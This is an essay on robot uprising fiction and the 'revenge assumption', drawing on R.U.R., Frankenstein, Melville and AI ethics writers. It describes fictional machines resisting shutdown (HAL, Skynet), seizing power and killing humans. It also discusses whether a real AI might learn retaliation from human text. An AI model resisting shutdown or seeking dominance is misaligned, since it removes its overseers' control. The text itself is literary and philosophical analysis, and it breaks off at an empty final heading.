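# Robot Uprising Stories and the Assumption of Revenge

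## What is a robot uprising story, and what does it assume about a freed machine?

In a robot uprising story, machines made to serve people turn on them as a group. In the standard plot, people build machines to work for them, and the machines become aware of themselves and their position, break free of human command, and then kill or rule their makers. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) in popular culture, dates the plot's arrival in science fiction to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and follows it through films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In each of them, a machine gains consciousness and acts outside its intended function. According to Goode, the machine is dangerous because people designed it to exceed human powers.

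Many writers of these stories also assume, usually without argument, that a machine that has escaped or won release from human command will want to punish the people it used to serve. This revenge assumption is easy to miss because a fictional machine can be dangerous for several other reasons, and a massacre looks much the same on screen whatever the cause.

### Four reasons a fictional machine does harm

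Imagine a harbour where intelligent cranes do the loading.

- *Retaliation*, or revenge, is harm that a machine does because of a past wrong, beyond what winning or keeping its freedom requires. A freed crane finds its old foreman, now retired, and drops a container on the foreman's house.
- *Domination* means taking power over people because the machine wants to rule, whether or not anyone wronged it. A crane with a kind owner and no complaints seizes the port and appoints itself governor of the city.
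- *Defence* is violence by which a machine tries to avoid destruction, shutdown or renewed enslavement. A crane knocks down the technician who has come to wipe its memory.
- *Harm by obedience* is harm that a machine does by carrying out its orders exactly, with no hostile motive. Under orders to clear the quay by noon, a crane sweeps the dockers into the water along with the crates.

In *Revenge*, the philosopher Stainton (2006) describes the basic form of revenge as intending to harm someone because of an earlier harm. Someone who hurts an attacker to prevent another attack is practising deterrence, which belongs with defence. Stainton's example is tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating with a player who cooperates and defecting against one who defects. A player might feel aggrieved and enjoy the other side's losses, but would not be taking revenge if the actual reason for the move was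 to get a better result later. So an angry speech from a machine does not make its violence revenge. Stainton also separates revenge from retribution, in which someone returns a harm without malice because wrongs deserve it. When applied to fictional machines, the label "retaliation" covers both revenge and retribution, since both answer a past wrong.

A servant acting on a grudge can look like one that does harm only by obeying. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length plan for designing a benevolent AI, divides the old tales of wishes gone wrong into the diabolic and the golemic. A diabolic servant resents its orders and chooses a harmful interpretation, like the djinn who grants renewed youth by turning the wisher into a baby. A golemic servant does harm because it obeys without understanding what the person meant. Yudkowsky takes two examples from Terry Pratchett's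 novel *Feet of Clay*, in which golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

Well-known machines fall into several of these categories. *Rise, O Machines*, a 2014 Popular Science essay on robots in Hollywood, describes how HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, breaks down when the crew plan to switch it off, which is defence. Colossus, a military computer in a 1970 film, offers coexistence "only on my terms", which is domination. The artificial humans of *Blade Runner* are harder to place, because both fear of death and grievance drive them to kill the head of the company that built them. Their makers gave them very short lives and used them as soldiers and sex slaves.

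### The chain behind the revenge assumption

To get from a working machine to a vengeful one, a writer needs five claims:

1. Servitude wrongs the machine.
2. The machine resents this as a human would.
3. It blames all people.
4. Once free, it has the power to punish them.
5. It wants nothing else more.

All five claims have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That number is only an illustration, because the claims are not really independent. A machine that resents like a human may well blame like one too. But each claim can fail while the others hold, and each failure leads to a different story.

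The first assumption is that servitude wrongs the machine. According to an essay in The Conversation on masters and slaves in AI stories, people understand servitude as "antithetical to minds", and so presume that artificial minds will want to be free. The philosopher Petersen (2007) disagrees in *The ethics of robot servitude*. Petersen accepts that enslaving a robot with a human-like mind would be wrong, but takes slavery to require work against the worker's will. An engineer might instead build a robot that wants the work, much as a retriever enjoys fetching. A laundry robot, for example, could find the smell of clean clothes intensely rewarding and arrive at the house hoping to do some washing. Petersen defends this only for minds that have such desires from the start, and holds that altering an existing person to make them servile is wrong, whatever they are made of.

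Critics answer that the same reasoning would permit breeding contented human servants, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly hard to explain why that would be wrong, and that some of the better explanations do not apply to robots. For instance, breeding human servants might be wrong because it would divert them from their natural function, but robots have no function except the one their designers choose. If Petersen is right, a freed robot would keep doing the laundry and would not rebel.

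In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) takes the opposite side on the hardest version of the case, a servant with moral status that is happy, could leave at any time and never has to do anything immoral. Bales argues that creating it would still impair its autonomy. The servant wants things only because some human wants them, and it has that disposition because it suits its creators. Bales compares it with a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband, though she at least has some desires of her own. The argument depends on two premises that Bales admits are controversial: that a person's autonomy depends partly on relations with others, and that it depends partly on how the person came to have their desires. Philosophers have not settled this, but it matters less to the revenge assumption than one might expect. Even if Bales is right that the servant has been wronged, the servant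 has no complaint about it, so any distress in such a story would be felt by human onlookers.

The story therefore has to assume resentment separately, and Yudkowsky doubts that resentment comes with intelligence. A person who is punched in the nose feels a rush of adrenaline, makes fists, and hits back unless they restrain themselves. A young AI would notice that something bad had happened and look for ways to avoid a repeat. It might stand somewhere else next time, ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, or ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would be a strange response to invent from scratch, because it seems only to add a second injury. Humans evolved the reflex because people are less likely to hit someone who will hit back, and they had it long before anyone could reason about why it works. Complicated instincts do not appear in software by themselves.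 An AI might retaliate if doing so served its other goals, but it would feel no need to.

That argument works best for a machine designed from scratch. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI that had read through internet archives would have met thousands of hints that humans retaliate, and that a fairly stupid one might copy the response from human literature. This concession matters more now that developers train language models, AI systems that learn to predict and produce text, on enormous quantities of human writing. In fiction, the author can give the machine human feelings. Without them, the machine would hold no grudge, because being freed would have solved the problem of captivity.

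On Stainton's account, an avenger must also believe that the target is responsible for the harm; a person who lashes out at whoever is nearest is venting anger. Revenge on a whole group makes sense only to someone who believes in collective responsibility, the idea that every member shares the blame for what the group did. A machine bent on punishing humanity must therefore blame all humans, even though most of them never built it, owned it or gave it an order. Without that belief, it would have reason to take revenge only on the people it held individually responsible, such as its owner.

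The claim that the machine has the power to strike is the easiest for writers to grant, because a rebelling machine still has the strength and intelligence that made it worth building. But the claim can be false. A single domestic robot that has to recharge every night can't fight a war, and if it escapes alone, the story is about a fugitive hunted by humans. Yudkowsky adds that a machine able to strike might find it far more trouble than it is worth, with a crowd of onlookers shouting for its destruction.

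Finally, a robot uprising story assumes that a freed machine would choose revenge over anything else it could do. In the film *Her*, as Goode describes it, an AI companion called Samantha outgrows the lonely man who fell in love with her and leaves to join other AIs. He is sad but unharmed. In *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava escapes from the maker who keeps her locked up and leaves Caleb, the man who tried to rescue her, apparently to die. Goode reads her as indifferent to his fate, which would mean she wasn't taking revenge on him. A viewer could also see it as self-defence, since Caleb knows she is a robot.

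A machine that doesn't want revenge can still be dangerous, because it might try to dominate people, harm them in defending itself, or cause harm by obeying orders. Yudkowsky complained that Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* instead raises worries such as a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it has never occurred to the AI that this is bad.

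### Revolt and retaliation

Uprising stories often combine the machine's escape with the slaughter of humans, which makes it hard to tell whether the machine wants revenge. Killing its guards on the way out shows that it wants to be free. To judge whether it also wants to punish people, we have to look at what it does later, when it could stop killing.

The English philosopher John Locke gave a classic defence of using violence to escape in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argues that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. The victim may kill the aggressor, because he can reasonably suppose that someone who would take his freedom would take everything else too, including his life. Locke had human beings in mind, but a reader who accepts a fictional machine as a person can extend the same right to it.

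Locke also considers when the war ends, which is not always at the moment of escape. Between people who live under a common law, it ends when the force ends, because the injured side can take its case to a judge. Where there is no judge, or the courts pervert justice to deny a remedy, the war continues until the aggressor offers peace on terms that repair the wrong and keep the innocent safe in the future. A freed machine may well have no court that will hear it and a former owner who wants it back. As long as that is true, its violence can still be part of the revolt.

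Suppose the harbour cranes break out, and the city recognises their freedom in a treaty, pays them for their years of work and destroys the codes that controlled them. If the cranes flatten the foremen's village a year later, that is retaliation. If they flatten it during the breakout, the act is harder to classify, and the answer depends on whether the foremen were still trying to recapture them. Locke's right allows force only against the aggressor, so it would not cover harming the foremen's children in either case.

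A machine can try to kill everyone without seeking revenge. Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*, sets out to exterminate humanity, which Goode attributes to self-preservation. This counts as defence because Skynet is not retaliating for a past wrong.

### The word "robot"

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Science Friday's *the origin of the word robot* traces it to central European serfdom, in which tenants paid rent to a lord in labour. The root *rob* means slave, according to the word history *robot / android* (2025). English writers used "robot" for the serf system long before anyone applied it to an artificial being. In *Hungary and Transylvania* (1839), John Paget complains that rent by "robot or forced labour" rewards idleness, because it fixes the number of days but not the amount of work. The Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions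 of 1848, some forty years before Čapek's birth.

Čapek published *R.U.R.*, short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*, in 1920, and it reached the stage in 1921, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot*. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot". Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) translates Čapek's own account from a newspaper of December 1933. He had thought of calling his artificial workers *Laboři* but found it too literal, so he went to Josef, who was painting and muttered "Roboti" with a paintbrush in his mouth. The play opened on Broadway in 1922, and by that December an American film reviewer could call an actress replaceable by a robot without mentioning the play.

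Čapek imagined his robots as products of chemistry rather than mechanics, made of a new organic substance that behaved like living matter. He explained this in a 1935 newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, where he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the notion that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He admitted that the metal version had by then replaced his own.

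### Landmark works

- 1920: *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek. Artificial workers rise up and kill all but one of the human race.
- 1947: "With Folded Hands", story by Jack Williamson. Robots with orders to guard people from harm stop them doing almost anything.
- 1967: "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", story by Harlan Ellison. A military supercomputer destroys humanity and keeps five people to torture.
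- 1968: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film by Stanley Kubrick. A spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.
- 1970: *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, film by Joseph Sargent. American and Soviet defence computers join forces and take control of the world.
- 1982: *Blade Runner*, film by Ridley Scott. Artificial humans escape from service and come to Earth in search of longer lives.
- 1984: *The Terminator*, film by James Cameron. A machine travels back in time to prevent the birth of a human resistance leader.
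- 1999: *The Matrix*, film by the Wachowskis. Machines keep humanity captive in a simulated world.
- 2003: *Battlestar Galactica*, television remake. Humanity's former machine servants return and nearly wipe it out.
- 2013: *Her*, film by Spike Jonze. An AI companion leaves the man who loves her.
- 2014: *Ex Machina*, film by Alex Garland. A captive robot escapes from her maker's house.

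## Did the first stories blame revenge?

The uprising story draws on three early works: Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), Herman Melville's short story "The Bell-Tower" (1855) and Čapek's *R.U.R.* In all of them, people make artificial beings and die because of it. Only Shelley makes revenge the clear motive, and her creature was never anyone's servant. Melville's machine kills while doing its job. Čapek's robots give several reasons for wiping out humanity, but revenge is not one of them.

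### *Frankenstein*

Victor Frankenstein, a student at the university of Ingolstadt, hopes that a new species will bless him as its creator. He isn't trying to build a worker, and he has given little thought to what happens after he makes the creature. When it opens its eyes, he finds it so ugly that he runs out of the room. He runs again when it comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand. The creature is therefore free from its first night, with no owner, no orders and no name. What Victor does to it is closer to abandoning a baby than to exploiting a slave.

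The creature is slow to turn violent. After villagers drive it off with stones, it hides in a shed beside a cottage and spends months watching the De Laceys, the poor family who live there. It learns to speak and read by eavesdropping on them, and it gathers firewood for them at night. When it introduces itself, the blind father is kind, but his son Felix comes home and beats it with a stick. The creature could tear Felix apart but holds back. That night it declares "everlasting war against the species", and above all against its maker, and after the family moves out it burns down the empty cottage. On the way to Geneva it pulls a drowning girl out of a river. A man misunderstands and shoots it, and it vows vengeance on all mankind.

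Two people are dead before the creature asks Victor to make it a mate, though it is easy to misremember his refusal as the reason it starts killing. Near Geneva it meets a small boy and thinks of carrying him off to raise as a friend, since a child might be too young to have learned to hate ugliness. The boy, Victor's brother William, struggles and threatens it with his father, M. Frankenstein. The creature tells him "you shall be my first victim" and strangles him. Then it plants a portrait from the body on a young woman, Justine Moritz, and a court has her executed for the murder.

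On an Alpine glacier, the creature tells Victor its history, then asks him to make it a mate of its own kind. It promises that the pair will go to "the vast wilds of South America", live on acorns and berries, and never let a human see them again. If he refuses, it will kill the rest of the people he loves. Victor agrees. Months later, in a hut in Orkney, he tears the half-made female to pieces because he fears that she might turn out worse than the first and that the pair might breed. The creature then kills Victor's best friend, Henry Clerval, and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride, Elizabeth. It never kills Victor, who has to live with what it has done. Victor chases it into the Arctic, where a ship picks him up and he dies. The creature then tells the ship's captain that it is going to burn itself to death.

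The creature is the most famous avenger in the tradition, and it is clearly retaliating. It names the wrong and the man who did it, and chooses victims whose deaths will hurt him. But its story lacks several elements of the revenge assumption. The creature never served anyone. It talks of war on the whole species, but it kills William, Clerval and Elizabeth because of their tie to Victor. It picks Justine, the exception, because she is one of the people who smile on everybody else and would never smile on it. The creature also wants company more than revenge. After two deaths, it offers to give up the rest of its vengeance in exchange for a companion and a life in the wilderness. Victor has good reason to distrust a promise that comes with a threat, so the offer doesn't make the creature harmless.

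Later readers applied the novel to cases that Shelley did not describe. British politicians soon used the creature in arguments about slavery. Isaac Asimov, who objected to the plot, called the fear of artificial beings the "Frankenstein complex".

### "The Bell-Tower"

Unlike Shelley's creature, Melville's machine has a job, a master and even a pair of manacles. The story takes place in Renaissance Italy, where a rich republic hires a brilliant mechanic called Bannadonna to build a bell tower three hundred feet high. While he is casting the great bell, his workmen shrink back from the molten metal, and he kills one of them with a ladle. A judge and a priest forgive him. He then shuts himself away to build a metal figure to strike the hours in place of a human watchman. The townspeople later guess that this was a first model for something much bigger, a mechanical labourer called Talus, stronger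 than a lion and as patient as an ass. Talus would have been an "iron slave to Bannadonna, and, through him, to man".

Bannadonna has promised the crowd that the bell will strike at one o'clock on the opening day, but they hear a dull thud instead. Two magistrates climb the tower and find him dead beside the bell. The figure is standing over him with its manacled arms raised as if to hit him again.

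Readers of Melville's "The Bell-Tower" may disagree about why the automaton killed its maker, depending on which printing they read. When the story first appeared, in *Putnam's Monthly Magazine* in August 1855, Melville placed three sentences above it, supposedly from a private manuscript. In the first, he writes that "like negroes, these powers own man sullenly", where "own" means "acknowledge as master", and that while serving they "plot revenge". He doesn't explain "these powers", but above this story they are almost certainly the forces that people harness in machines. It would be hard to find a plainer early statement of the revenge assumption. Melville dropped the sentences when he collected the story in *The Piazza Tales* in 1856. The modern Standard Ebooks edition also omits them, and the word "revenge" never occurs in the tale itself.

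The tale does describe an accident, in some detail. Bannadonna had wound up the figure so that it would stay in its sentry box until one o'clock, slide along an oiled groove to the bell, strike it, and slide back. The stroke was to land where two sculpted girls, who stand for the first two hours, clasp hands. After setting the machine, he went to touch up the face of one of the girls, Una, whose strange smile had bothered the magistrates, and became so absorbed that he lost track of the time. The figure came out on schedule and struck his head, which was between it and the bell. His body then blocked the groove, so the machine couldn't slide back. Melville sums up: "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him."

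The machine works like a clock and harms the man only because he is in its way. This is harm by pure obedience, since the machine doesn't interpret orders and so can't misread them.

Melville doesn't fully commit to the clockwork explanation, though. His narrator presents it as the guess of a few "less unscientific minds", admits that some links in it may be defective, and reports that most people preferred a supernatural one. The imagery also suggests revolt. The night before the death, people below the tower think they hear stifled screams, as if from an overworked engine. The figure looms over its maker like Jael, who in the Bible drives a tent peg through the head of a sleeping enemy general. A reader who has just read the epigraph will see a slave's revenge in these details, and Melville probably wanted to tempt that reader to do so.

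The third sentence of the epigraph fits the ending better than the first. In it Melville writes that man, trying to win more liberty, only "extends the empire of necessity". Bannadonna wanted to depend on no one, and he died on a timetable he had set himself. If anybody in the story gets revenge, it is the dead workman. When Bannadonna hit him, a splinter flew into the molten metal and left a flaw in the great bell, which Bannadonna covered up. At Bannadonna's funeral the bell breaks loose at the flaw and crashes to the ground. So "The Bell-Tower" is good evidence that the idea of the vengeful machine existed in 1855, but it gives little reason to think that Bannadonna's machine wanted vengeance.

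### What the robots of *R.U.R.* want

Unlike Shelley and Melville, Čapek wrote about an uprising. His robots are workers who revolt together, so *R.U.R.* is the best test of the three. David Wyllie's English translation, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (2010), includes several exchanges about motive that the older standard translation lacks.

At the start the robots appear to mind nothing. Helena Glory comes to the island factory on behalf of a League of Humanity that hopes to free them, but she can't find one that wants to be freed. Sulla, a typist, calmly says that she would let the staff cut her open. The managers explain that robots have no will and feel no pleasure. They also feel almost no pain, though Dr Gall, the head of research, is trying to change that, because robots keep injuring themselves in the machinery and pain would protect the stock. Now and then a robot smashes whatever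 it is holding, or stands still and grinds its teeth. The managers call this "robot cramp" and scrap the robot, while Helena calls it a soul.

Ten years later Helena is married to the director general, Harry Domin. Human workers have risen against the robots and smashed them, and the robots, now armed, have killed many people. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. Radius, a robot with an exceptionally large brain, has wrecked some of the factory's moulds and is due to be scrapped. Helena had put him in the library so he could read everything and prove that robots were as good as people.

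In R.U.R., Helena asks the robot Radius why he hates people so much. He replies that people only give orders and can't work as robots can. When she asks whether anyone has harmed him, he answers, "You say words." He doesn't mention that his makers sell robots, work them until they wear out and destroy the ones that misbehave.

He reveals what he does want as Helena bargains with him. When he says he wants no master, she promises that nobody would give him orders. When he says he wants to be the master of others, she offers to have him put in charge of other robots. He then says that he wishes "to be the master of people", and she tells him he has gone mad. Her offers of freedom and rank don't satisfy him because he wants to dominate people.

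Kinyon (1999) points out in *The Phenomenology of Robots* that the last demand is even stronger in Czech. Czech speakers can leave out "I" because the verb ending supplies it. Radius leaves it out of his first two demands but includes it in the last, which is about people: *Já chci být pánem lidí*. Kinyon translates the noun *pán* as "lord", but it can also mean "master" or "sir".

A moment later Gall jabs a needle into Radius's hand to test his reflexes, and Radius says there was no need for that. This is the closest he comes to complaining about how anyone treats him, and he says it after he has announced what he wants.

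Kinyon explains Radius through the German philosopher Hegel, who described a struggle in which each side risks its life to make the other recognise it as master. The winner needs the loser alive, because a dead opponent can't recognise anyone. On this reading, Radius wants prestige, but by killing the humans he destroys the only ones who could give it to him. Kinyon thinks that when Radius speaks for robots in general, he is covering up a private will to power.

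That reading fits Radius very well, but it fits the revolt as a whole less well. Kinyon treats the robots' manifesto as Radius's propaganda, but Čapek doesn't reveal who wrote it, and Domin says he would like to know. The first robot union forms in Le Havre. A firm there had bought Damon, another of Gall's special robots, while Radius was on the island among the books.

The manifesto arrives in bundles by mail boat. In it the robots declare that man is their enemy, that they are more developed, stronger and more intelligent than people, and that man is a parasite on them. "Parasite" is the only word here that sounds like a grievance, since a parasite takes without giving, but the robots don't go on to list any wrongs. They order all robots to kill every man and woman and to destroy everything except factories, railways, mines and raw materials. Then all robots must return to work, because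 "it is imperative that work continue". That order would be surprising if they wanted to avenge forced labour.

### Whom the humans blame

While the robots surround Domin's house, the managers inside argue about what caused the uprising. They offer at least four explanations, and Čapek has a character make a decent case for each.

Gall begins by blaming the governments of Europe for turning robots into soldiers. The audience has already heard a newspaper report of robot troops killing more than seven hundred thousand people, and Helena has noticed its most important detail, that a human commander gave the order. Alquist, the head of construction, answers that the crime was making robots at all. He blames science, technology, everyone in the room, and the shareholders, who cared only about their dividends. Domin replies furiously that he never worked for the dividend and wanted to end poverty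 and drudgery for good. Nothing in the play suggests that he is lying, but his good intentions did not prevent the uprising.

Gall then confesses that he has been secretly altering robots for three years, chiefly their "level of irritability". He believes this explains almost everything, because the altered robots stopped being machines, became aware of their strength and now hate mankind. Helena interrupts to say that she begged him to do it. She was afraid the robots might come to hate people, and thought they couldn't if they were a little more like people. Domin replies, "Nobody could hate man as much as man!"

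Busman, the commercial director, asks Gall how many robots he altered. Gall says a few hundred at most. Busman replies that this is about one in a million, which is practically insignificant. He thinks the real cause was the number of robots, because an uprising was bound to happen once they were stronger than people. He says customers determined that number, not management, through many small, greedy orders.

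Busman's arithmetic is sound, but his conclusion is weaker, because a revolt doesn't need a million leaders and both Radius and Damon came from Gall's small batch. Ordinary robots have obeyed orders all their lives, and no agitator had managed to rouse them until the call from Le Havre. Quite possibly, most of the robots at the garden fence hate nobody and are carrying out the manifesto as they would any other instructions. In that case, much of the massacre would be harm by obedience, with robots now giving the orders. Čapek does not settle the point. Robot cramp occurred long before Gall's experiments, so some kind of defiance may have been there all along.

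But Busman is partly right too. Without the millions behind them, a few hundred irritable robots would have been treated as faulty machines and repaired. The explanations work best together. The pursuit of profit led to millions of robots being built, war trained them, and Gall gave a few of them minds capable of using those numbers and that training.

Hatred plays a part. Helena and Gall both say that the robots hate people, and Radius never denies it. But this would be revenge only if the hatred were a response to some past wrong, and Gall links it instead to the robots' discovery of their own strength. A strong servant who despises a weak master may want to be rid of him even if the master has always been polite.

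### After the massacre

The robots kill everyone on the island except Alquist. Radius spares him because he "works with his hands like a robot" and can build houses for them. This looks like a practical decision by a new employer, but it could also mean that Radius objects to idle people rather than to all people, which would bring him closer to a rebel with a grievance. His victory speech is less ambiguous. He says that the world belongs to the strongest and that "Who wishes to live must dominate."

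In the last act Alquist asks the robots why they destroyed mankind. One says that they wanted to become people. Radius says that they wanted to live, and that they were more capable. Another robot tells Alquist, "You gave us weapons. We had to become the masters." Yet another says that they had seen the mistakes people made. Damon, who by now heads the robot government, says that to be like people "it is necessary to kill and to dominate", and he advises Alquist to read the history books.

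The motives are mixed, and include both domination and the wish to survive. Damon adds imitation, which falls outside the usual four reasons for a machine to do harm. The robots wanted to be human, looked up how humans behave, and copied what they found. Damon's answer condemns people for setting a bad example, whereas a revenge story would condemn them for being cruel masters.

The robots show no satisfaction in their victory. They have increased their working hours and no longer have room to store what they make. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, they say it is for the next generation. But there won't be a next generation, because robots can't breed and the factory turns out only lumps of bloody meat. Helena burned the instructions for making robots on the morning of the attack, hoping to close the factory. So the robots, having exterminated mankind, now send ships all over the world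 to look for survivors. They have also begun to suffer. One says they used to be machines, but "by means of pain and horror" they have obtained a soul. They now call people their fathers.

Damon orders Alquist to find the secret of life by experimenting on living robots. When Alquist picks him as the first subject, Damon hesitates and asks why it must be him. He goes through with it, screams on the table, and staggers back on stage wrapped in a bloody sheet to say that it is better to be alive. Kinyon sees Damon as the opposite of Radius, a leader who believes in sacrificing individuals for the group and learns during the operation that he is an individual himself.

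The play ends with two other robots, Primus and a female robot named after Helena. They look at the sunrise together, and she combs his hair and laughs at the result. When Alquist pretends he is going to dissect one of them, each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve, and what they want from their freedom has nothing to do with the people who made them.

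### What English readers lost

For decades, most English-speaking readers knew Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* through Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's version. It is much shorter than the Czech original, and several of its cuts and changes affect the robots' motive for revolting.

| Moment | Selver and Playfair | Wyllie |
|---|---|---|
| Helena questions Radius | She asks why he hates people | She also asks whether anyone has harmed him |
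| Gall examines Radius | He pricks him, then tells him that the mill will grind him to powder; Radius trembles | He pricks him |
| Domin describes his dream | An aristocracy fed by "millions of mechanical slaves" | An aristocracy, with no mention of slaves |
| The robots explain the killing | They could do everything, and "It had to be" | They wanted to live and to become people, and people had armed them |
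| A robot appeals to history | Radius | Damon |
| The last words | "Adam—Eve" | Alquist's long speech about love and the survival of life |

In a 1991 article quoted at length in the class blog post *RUR* (2013), the critic Merritt Abrash compared Selver's text with Claudia Novack-Jones's 1989 translation. Abrash found that the older text lacks seventeen of her seventy-four pages, including more than half of the last act. It also softens the language. "Organism" becomes "mechanism", and "bloody chunks of meat" become "shapeless clods", which must have helped audiences picture robots as metal. Selver may not deserve all the blame. Robert Philmus, also quoted in the post, argued in 2001 that neither of the two editions under Selver's name represents his original work, and called the result "translation by committee". The journal Blackbird describes the acting edition, which also credits Playfair,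 as an apparent adaptation of Selver's translation for the Theatre Guild in New York. Blackbird's editors also found that both American editions omit Alquist's closing speech, while an Oxford paperback includes it.

The changes did not explicitly turn the play into a revenge story, because no robot in the Selver and Playfair text says it is taking revenge on people. Radius still wants to be master over people, the robots still order themselves back to work, and the line about history remains as "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." Giving that line to Radius makes some sense, since he ran the library.

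The older text omits most of the evidence against revenge. It leaves out Helena's question about harm, which Radius passes over, and the robots' talk of wanting to live and to become people. This gives the massacre less of a reason, so an audience will supply one, and the phrase "mechanical slaves" would point many of them towards revenge. Gall's threat about the mill also matters, because in this version he finds Radius sweating with fear, his heart fluttering like a human one, and Radius later leads the attack. A spectator could reasonably conclude that Radius was fighting for his life, or that he was taking revenge on the people who had threatened it.

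English readers have since had translations by Novack-Jones, Wyllie and, in 2024, Štěpán Šimek. The play's reputation may be harder to correct than its English text. Abrash suspected that readers had long dismissed *R.U.R.* as an early example of a hackneyed theme, which he described in the words of the science fiction writer Brian Aldiss as "robots take over and wipe out humanity". This is a fair summary of the plot, but it leaves out the motive for the uprising, which Čapek's characters spend most of an act arguing about.

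The robots in *R.U.R.* talk about strength, survival and becoming human. When Helena asks them about harm and Alquist asks about the killing, they don't cite an injury in reply. A reader can still infer revenge from how they behave. They hate people, call them parasites, and kill far more of them than freedom could require, though wiping out a rival serves domination just as well as revenge. They also have real wrongs to avenge, whether or not they mention them.

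## Why are fictional robots compared with slaves?

Readers who think Čapek's robots have wrongs to avenge usually see them as slaves. Writers had been comparing slaves with machines for more than two thousand years before *R.U.R.* Some meant only that a machine could do a slave's work, which alone would give it nothing to avenge. Others meant that keeping a machine in service would wrong it, as slavery wrongs a person.

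### Tools that work by themselves

In the *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle counts slaves among the instruments of a Greek household. A ship's pilot, he writes, has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout, and a slave is likewise "a living possession". He then imagines tools that work by themselves, like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which enter the gods' assembly of their own accord. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, he argues, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

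The SF Encyclopedia describes the self-moving tripods in Aristotle as prototypes of a working class that could replace slaves. This credits him with a little too much, since he gives no sign of expecting such tools and mentions them to explain why masters need slaves. The self-weaving shuttle he also imagines has no feelings about its work, so it would replace a slave without becoming one.

Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason but do not possess it. He reports that others thought slavery rested on law alone and was unjust, and he concedes that nature often gives a slave the body or soul of a free man. He says that a natural master and a natural slave are friends who want the same things, but that the opposite is true when only law and force hold the relation together. He therefore expected forced servitude to make enemies. His natural slave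 was a fiction that suited slaveholders. However, an engineer might one day build something close to it, a machine whose only purpose is to serve, and by Aristotle's reasoning that machine would be its owner's friend.

Other people imagined machines shaped like servants. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter on artificial women, mentions the golden statues that help Hephaestus in the *Iliad* and drawings by the engineer al-Jazari (1136–1206) of mechanical slave girls filling a king's glass with wine. Resenha Crítica's review of the essay collection *AI Narratives* (2020) quotes Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas's conclusion that the ancients already thought of such machines as "artificial slaves", ranking above an oar and below a human being.

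### Canning's creature

In March 1824 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, made the comparison in reverse, likening enslaved people to an artificial man. Parliament had resolved the year before to improve the condition of slaves in the colonies, and Canning was presenting the government's rules for Trinidad. The rules banned the whipping of women and the use of the whip in the fields, prohibited sales that split families, and let enslaved people buy their freedom. Canning refused to free everyone at once, and he also rejected a plan by the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton to free only the children.

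Canning told the House of Commons that an enslaved man had "the form and strength of a man, but the intellect only of a child". He said that freeing such a man suddenly would be like making the creature in "a recent romance". He was describing *Frankenstein*, though he didn't name it. In his account, the maker builds a giant, fails to give it any sense of right and wrong, and finds that he has created "a more than mortal power of doing mischief".

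Canning misdescribed the novel. Shelley's creature learns kindness by watching a family and turns violent after people reject it, so an accurate summary would have helped Buxton's argument more than Canning's. Canning's version also leaves out revenge. He feared an uprising and alluded to recent trouble in Demerara, where enslaved people had rebelled in 1823, but the danger in his comparison is strength without judgement. A creature with no moral sense can't believe that anyone has wronged it, so it can't want revenge.

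Other parts of the speech weaken the comparison. Canning thought a parent who could buy one person's freedom might well free their child instead of themselves, which nobody would expect of a being with no perception of right and wrong.

### Mechanical slaves for American homes

American supporters of industry had talked of machines as new slaves since the nineteenth century. Abnet (2020), in *The American Robot*, describes how the electrical company Westinghouse turned the idea into a stage act. In late 1930, Westinghouse engineer Phillips Thomas appeared at the Armour Institute in Chicago with a black-skinned rubber robot in overalls, which he called Rastus after a minstrel-show character. The robot sat with an apple on its head while Thomas, playing William Tell, fired a beam of light from a bow. The light tripped a switch, a fuse went off, and the apple fell. In its usual act, the robot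 also swept the floor, and stood and sat on command.

The next day, the *Chicago Daily Tribune* announced that Thomas had told of "New Slaves". It meant electrons, which it recommended because they "are all exactly alike and can be depended on". *Energy Slaves* (Johnson, 2016) reports that a southern paper called the robot itself a "mechanical negro". In 1930 the president of Westinghouse made an argument similar to Aristotle's, writing that without the exploitation of the "muscles of others" nobody would have art, science or leisure (quoted by Abnet in a passage reproduced on the blog *(Roughly) Daily*).

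Westinghouse built six mechanical men and women between 1927 and 1939. Abnet thinks the company was trying to calm a public that had grown sceptical of machines and had seen robots run out of control in magazines and films. The slave in this advertising was a comforting figure because it had no individuality and so no means of resisting. The comparison was still in use in February 1950, when a newspaper printed Norman and Amelia Lobsenz's *Here come the Robots!* (republished by a trade magazine in 2014), which predicted "humanoid slaves" within 25 years. Comparing robots with slaves was a risky way to reassure people, because real slaves had rebelled, and an audience that took the comparison seriously could expect the machines to do the same.

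Slaves were not the only model for fictional robots. According to a review of Abnet's book for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, Abnet finds two opposite figures in American culture, the humanised robot and the mechanised human. The mechanised human is a factory worker whom mass production has turned into a machine, and the review places *R.U.R.* in this category.

### What the stories are about

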